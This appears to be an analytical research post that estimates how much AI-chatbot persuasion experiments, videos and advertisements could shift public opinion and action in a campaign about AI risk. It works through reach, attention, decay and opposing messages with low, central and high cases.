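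Combining this with decay brings the expected effect much closer to the measured one. If everyone had encountered one short argument with two thirds of the open conversation's initial effect, and that effect had faded at GPT-4o's rate, about 0.12 standard deviations would remain. That is still more than three times Kalla's estimate, though close to the upper end of the confidence interval. If only 29% of people had encountered such an argument, as in the invented example above, the result would be 0.034. The close match with Kalla's estimate is partly luck, but it shows that no single explanation has to account for the whole gap.

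People who raise an economic policy with a chatbot may also be unusually hard to persuade, because they are likely to know more about it. In the UK experiments, the AI had a smaller advantage over humans among better-informed participants. The open conversation reached everyone in its group, including people who would never have raised the subject.

### Open persuasion and demand effects

Participants in the open conversation could easily tell which answer the chatbot wanted, while those in the stealth group had little reason to suspect that anyone was trying to change their mind. A demand effect could therefore have inflated the open group's 0.36 without affecting the stealth group's 0.034. De Quidt and colleagues estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Subtracting that much would leave 0.23, still nearly seven times the stealth effect.

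Openness about persuasion can also make people resist it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before their conversation disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions. The card made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 UK policies tested, by at least 2 points on each. This consistency is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the statistical method pulls the separate estimates towards their average. Still, such a warning seems to weaken a chatbot's effect, so the open conversation probably succeeded despite its openness. Its main advantage was presumably the time people spent on the argument.

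### What the chat records could show

The participants' conversations could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could compare everyone who raised the policy in the stealth group with everyone who raised it in the ordinary-chatbot group. The two chatbots should behave the same way until someone first mentions the policy, so these people should be alike apart from the reply they received. The comparison of people who answered the door in Miami worked the same way. Comparing people within the stealth group who did and did not raise the policy would be misleading, because they probably had different opinions to begin with.

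If 20% of each group, or about 210 people, raised the policy and accounted for the whole stealth effect, the effect among them would be 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.10. That is a clearer signal than 0.034 with a standard error of 0.044, but the confidence interval would still run from about zero to 0.36. An experiment designed to make this comparison would need a larger sample or a subject that comes up more often.

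The researchers would also need to know when each person's opinion changed. They could send short surveys on varied topics throughout the eight weeks and look at answers given soon after the policy first came up. If the effect was large then but small at the end, that would indicate decay. If it was small from the start, it would be more likely that the arguments were weak or people weren't paying attention. If it was large and lasting but only in a few people, the problem would be low exposure.

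### Persuasion outside experiments

Other evidence also suggests that the main difficulty is getting people's attention. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants volunteer their attention. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand targeted.

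If everyone who replied had moved by 21 percentage points, as people did after Kalla's open conversation, support among all targeted voters would have risen by less than 0.4 points. But some of the texts may not have been meant to persuade. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using the technology to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

Tadepalli also cites foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on such operations attracted a substantial real audience. This is evidence that few people saw the posts, but it doesn't show whether the posts would have persuaded people who read them.

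Tadepalli's argument from the midterm results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether Republicans would have done even worse without the advertisements. An AI-generated advertisement also lacks the advantages of a conversation.

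### An open campaign about AI risk

A campaign about AI risk could raise the subject itself, through advertisements, public events, canvassers or invitations to talk to a chatbot. By Kalla's estimates, one open conversation each with about 9% of an audience would shift the whole audience's average attitude as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion aimed at everyone in it. The stealth result is therefore a poor forecast for a campaign that can pay to reach people.

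The open result would be too optimistic a forecast, because a campaign can pay to show people a video but can't make them watch it closely. Even 9% may be hard to reach when only 1.7% of voters answer a text. People who accept an invitation to discuss AI risk will also tend to be interested in it already. They may know most of the arguments, in which case a conversation would affect them less than it affects people assigned to one in an experiment.

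The format may matter less than whether people take in the message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a video of a teacher explaining a personal reason for supporting the immigration policy was about as persuasive as the chatbot, both immediately and five weeks later. If a campaign can get many more people to watch a video than to talk to a chatbot, the video could easily have the larger total effect.

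People might discuss AI with chatbots more often than they discuss a particular economic policy, for example when they ask whether they will lose their jobs. If so, a company that controlled a popular chatbot could expose far more people to its arguments about AI than Kalla's chatbot could to arguments about economics. But campaign groups rarely control a popular chatbot, and using one secretly would be hard to reconcile with their aims. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A group that secretly used a chatbot to warn people about AI could be accused of manipulation, and could lose more trust than it had gained if it were discovered.

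Kalla's chatbot also argued against what each participant already believed. Many people have no settled view on extinction risk or particular AI laws, so a warning might sway them more easily once they paid attention to it. Others already agree with the campaign, so even a message they read carefully could raise their support only a little.

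## Estimating what an AI risk campaign would achieve from a survey effect

A survey effect describes people who received a message. A campaign needs to know how far it will have moved the whole public by a certain date, such as the day of a vote. Multiplying five numbers gives a rough answer:

effect on the public = immediate effect × share reached × share of those reached who attend × retained share × share left after opposing messages

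Suppose a video raises support for government action on AI by 6 percentage points in a survey, and a campaign shows it to 30% of adults. If they all paid attention, average support among all adults would rise by 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points. If only half do, the gain is 0.9 points. If 40% of the effect remains on the day of the vote, the gain falls to 0.36 points. Suppose also that by then, two in five of the viewers who paid attention have seen an opposing message that removed 55% of the effect on them. That leaves 78% of the gain, or 0.28 points, which is about 730,000 additional supporters among roughly 260 million American adults.

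### Where the numbers come from

All five numbers are assumptions, and so are the values in the low and high cases below, but there is some evidence for each.

The 6-point **immediate effect** is close to a result in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). The paper surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, some of whom read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points compared with a control group. A warning about extinction might have a larger or smaller effect. The low case uses 1 point, similar to the 1.3 points that AI Impacts' short arguments added to estimates of extinction risk. The high case uses 13 points, the immediate effect of the teacher's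 video about immigration in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The researchers chose that video because it had been so persuasive in earlier work.

**Reach.** 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, made one of the most successful AI safety videos so far. It dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid development of superhuman AI. *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* (2025) reports that the video cost about $160,000, including staff time, and received 8.9 million views. If every view had come from a different American adult, the video would have reached 3.4% of American adults. The true share must be lower, since some viewers lived elsewhere or watched twice, so the low case uses 3%. Reaching 30% would take about nine such videos with no overlap between their audiences.

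Paying for reach is easier. YouTube estimated that a month of unskippable ads could reach 42 million people, about 16% of American adults. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a comparison of AI safety channels, notes that 120 million Americans would have seen an $8 million, 30-second ad during that year's Super Bowl. The high case therefore uses 50%. A campaign can also pay creators who already have an audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the British non-profit ControlAI received about 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one paid collaboration and 1.8 million for a SciShow episode it sponsored.

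**Attention.** On average, people watched 29% of the *AI 2027* video and 35% of 80,000 Hours' next one. The comparison of channels uses 33% for creators who did not supply their own figures, and one creator replied that people watched 12% of his most viewed podcasts. These averages measure time, not how many people took in the message, since most viewers could have left early while a few stayed to the end. The average view of the *AI 2027* video still lasted more than nine minutes, longer than it takes to read most survey messages. The low case uses 0.3, and the example's 0.5 is somewhat generous.

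In the study with the teacher's video, 12 academics and campaign practitioners also guessed what share of a survey effect an unskippable YouTube advertisement would achieve. Their median guess was 14%, and individual guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, the figure used in the high case. Replacing 0.5 with the median guess in the worked example would cut the result from 0.28 points to 0.08.

The example's **retained share** of 0.4 matches how much of the effect of GPT-4o conversations on British policy opinions remained after a month. The high case uses 0.5, the share retained after a month for newspaper opinion pieces, and the low case uses 0.07, the share retained after eight weeks for climate messages.

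In a rare follow-up of a message about AI, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months after the first survey, and the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. This fits the low case, but the follow-up was too small to rule out the others. If the four groups were equal in size, the difference between any two would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. If 40% of the 6.7-point effect had lasted, the study would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

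**Opposing messages.** The 55% loss comes from the experiment in which people saw a message about the scientific consensus on climate change and then a false message. No measurement supports the assumption that 40% of viewers see such an opposing message. The low case assumes the message removes the whole effect on those viewers, leaving 0.6 of the overall effect. The high case assumes 0.9 remains.

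Opposing messages are well funded. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that political groups focused on AI, some for and some against more regulation, had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by July 2026. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, had raised over $100 million by June (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) quotes a WIRED article about marketing agencies that offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat.

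| | Low case | Worked example | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect (points) | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Share reached | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of those who attend | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Retained share | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Left after opposing messages | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| **Effect on the public (points)** | **0.0004** | **0.28** | **1.8** |
| Additional supporters among US adults | 1,000 | 730,000 | 4.6 million |

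The high result is about 4,600 times the low one. The true range is probably much narrower, because the five numbers are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. The high case also combines the audience of a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement with the effect of a three-minute video, which few campaigns could achieve. The worked example is much closer to the high case than the low one, mainly because it assumes a far larger reach than any AI safety video has had.

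The cases differ most in reach, which varies by a factor of 17. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research has concentrated on how persuasive a message is and neglected how many people see it.

### Forced exposure and self-selection

People in a survey have to take in the message. Battiston and colleagues did not let participants continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, which they could reread. Even so, about 41% made at least one mistake. Someone who misunderstands a video at home is not corrected. When Kalla's chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, its effect was about a tenth of that of an open conversation.

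Survey participants are also unusually willing to engage. The researchers who tested the teacher's video and a chatbot in surveys also advertised a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

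People also choose whether to watch a real campaign's material, so the survey effect can be misleading even for those who watch closely. Suppose half the public already supports AI regulation, and a video raises support by 12 points in the other half but has no effect on supporters. A representative survey would show an effect of 6 points. But if four in five of the people who choose to watch the video are already supporters, the average effect on viewers is only 2.4 points, and the estimate in the worked example falls from 0.28 points to 0.11.

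Something like this may have happened with the *AI 2027* video. 80,000 Hours announced it in a newsletter to 500,000 people, who were presumably more interested in the subject than most. YouTube then recommended it to other people. The share who clicked on it rose over time, which suggests that YouTube was getting better at finding people who already liked such videos. 80,000 Hours has no good data on who watched the video or whether they acted differently afterwards.

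Researchers could get a more realistic estimate by asking participants which of several videos they would choose, then assigning the videos at random anyway. To estimate its total effect, a campaign should multiply the average effect on participants who chose the AI video by its number of willing viewers. For advertisements that interrupt something else, the average effect on all participants is more relevant.

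### A check against presidential advertisements

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) provides a check on the assumed 6 points. The researchers ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 Americans over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, a random part of the sample watched one or two new campaign advertisements, while the control group watched a car insurance advertisement. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

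On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effect on voting intentions is not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about -0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. The researchers' *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight errors in the article without changing its conclusions.

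These effects were measured immediately after forced exposure, and 91% to 96% of people who watched a campaign advertisement remembered watching it. Low attention therefore cannot explain the small effects. If a video about AI worked no better, the estimate in the worked example would be 0.03 points.

The advertisements also differed little in their effects. The estimated standard deviation of their true effects on voting was 2 points, so one that moved votes by 6 points would be very unusual. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. These results suggest that a campaign is unlikely to find a message ten times better than average by testing many of them.

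Opinions on AI policy may be easier to change than a presidential vote, since few people have chosen a side. But the experiments provide no evidence that advertisements work better when people know less about the subject. Advertisements moved ratings by an estimated 0.123 points less during the primaries, when voters knew less about the candidates, than during the general election, though the difference was not statistically significant.

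The experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that had already aired hundreds of thousands, so they cannot show what the whole campaign achieved. The first few messages about a new subject could have a larger effect. A later field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested real digital advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times, and again found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

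### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only people who receive the campaign's message directly, but viewers can tell others about it. If each viewer passed it on to two people, who each moved a fifth as much as the viewer, the total effect would be 40% larger. In Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, half of the participants said they had become politically active on AI and automation or intended to, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. However, the researchers do not report whether people who had read a statement were more active than the control group.

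Online sharing seems to have added little to the audience of 80,000 Hours' videos. Links from outside YouTube brought in 4% of the *AI 2027* video's traffic and 1.1% of the next video's. News coverage could spread a message much further, but a campaign's effect includes only coverage that would not have appeared without it.

Politicians may also respond to what they believe the public thinks. A change of 0.28 points would be too small for them to see in polls, since even a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points, but they would notice letters from voters. ControlAI (2026) reports that between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. That is far too few people to shift average opinion, but ControlAI also won the support of more than 110 British lawmakers.

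Most of that support seems to have come from meetings. About half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed later backed its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that the more than 10,000 emails sent by ControlAI's British subscribers won over only five to ten lawmakers. The estimate is rough and has no comparison group, and the emails could also have made some lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting.

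Finally, later events could remind people of a message they had half forgotten. Someone who watched a video about AI escaping human control might remember it when a real incident makes the news, and take the incident more seriously. Even the industry's political spending could have this effect, because it made AI a more visible issue for voters, as Axios reports. But the same news also reaches people who never saw the video. The gap between the treated and control groups should widen after the incident if the news reminds viewers of the video, but shrink if everyone learns the same thing from the news, as may have happened after the television programme about automation in Arntz and colleagues' study.

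### Actions taken on the same day

A signature, like the donations to Save the Children, still counts after the change in the signer's opinion has faded, so a campaign that gets people to act at once can ignore the last two numbers in the formula.

Chatbots can persuade people to take such actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with neutral conversations, the persuasive ones raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and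 19.7 in the second.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

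These correlations are based on only 15 combinations, so the true figure could be anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Still, a campaign should not assume that the message that changes opinions most will also get the most people to act.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A self-selected audience is therefore less of a problem for a campaign that wants signatures, and may even be an advantage.

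A campaign also has to get people's attention. If one million people saw the Meta advertisement, and 0.9% of them talked to a chatbot that raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 1,700 signatures. At the prices in that test, each signature would cost roughly $18. This estimate is probably optimistic, because participants in the petition study were paid for their time and many people who came from Meta wrote only a couple of messages.

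Battiston and colleagues' experiment shows that a message can change what people want without making them act. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a Change.org petition. The optimistic statement and one that balanced hopes and fears reduced willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 points. The researchers conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but only these last two statements did so, and they are the ones an AI risk campaign is least likely to use. The experiment did not test warnings about extinction.

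Stated willingness was a poor guide to action. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did on the website. The link came at the end of the survey, after several more questions. The researchers could not match the signatures to the statements people had read.

The two studies differ most in what people were asked to do. The chatbots spent the whole conversation urging people to sign one particular petition, whereas the statements set out a politician's views and promises, and the petitions came later. The same-day argument therefore holds for a campaign that asks directly for something people can do at once. 80,000 Hours wants its viewers to act on what they have learned, but is not sure what to ask them to do.

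### Concern that rises without the campaign

By September 2026, most Americans already saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to the poll reported by The Express Tribune. A campaign starting now has fewer people left to convince than the experiments did. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene, so the pessimistic statement persuaded about 19% of the remaining 36%. If 80% had already wanted intervention, persuading the same proportion of the rest would have produced an effect of 3.7 percentage points instead of 6.7.

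Concern is also still rising, although the speed depends on the question. Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, barely up from 50% a year earlier. But GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac University polls, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). A message about jobs would therefore probably lose more of its effect than one about general unease, as people who never saw it catch up with those who did.

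A retained share measured on a subject with little news coverage, such as railway funding, therefore needs to be lowered before it is applied to AI. If the share is 40%, but the news would have persuaded half of those people anyway, the figure to use is 20%. A share measured on AI in 2026 would already reflect at least some of the news's effect, so lowering it again would count the same loss twice.

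People can be worried about AI without giving it much weight when they vote. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction likely did. A campaign could therefore still change how much AI matters to people even after most of them are concerned, but experiments on AI risk messages have mostly measured beliefs and policy support, not priorities.
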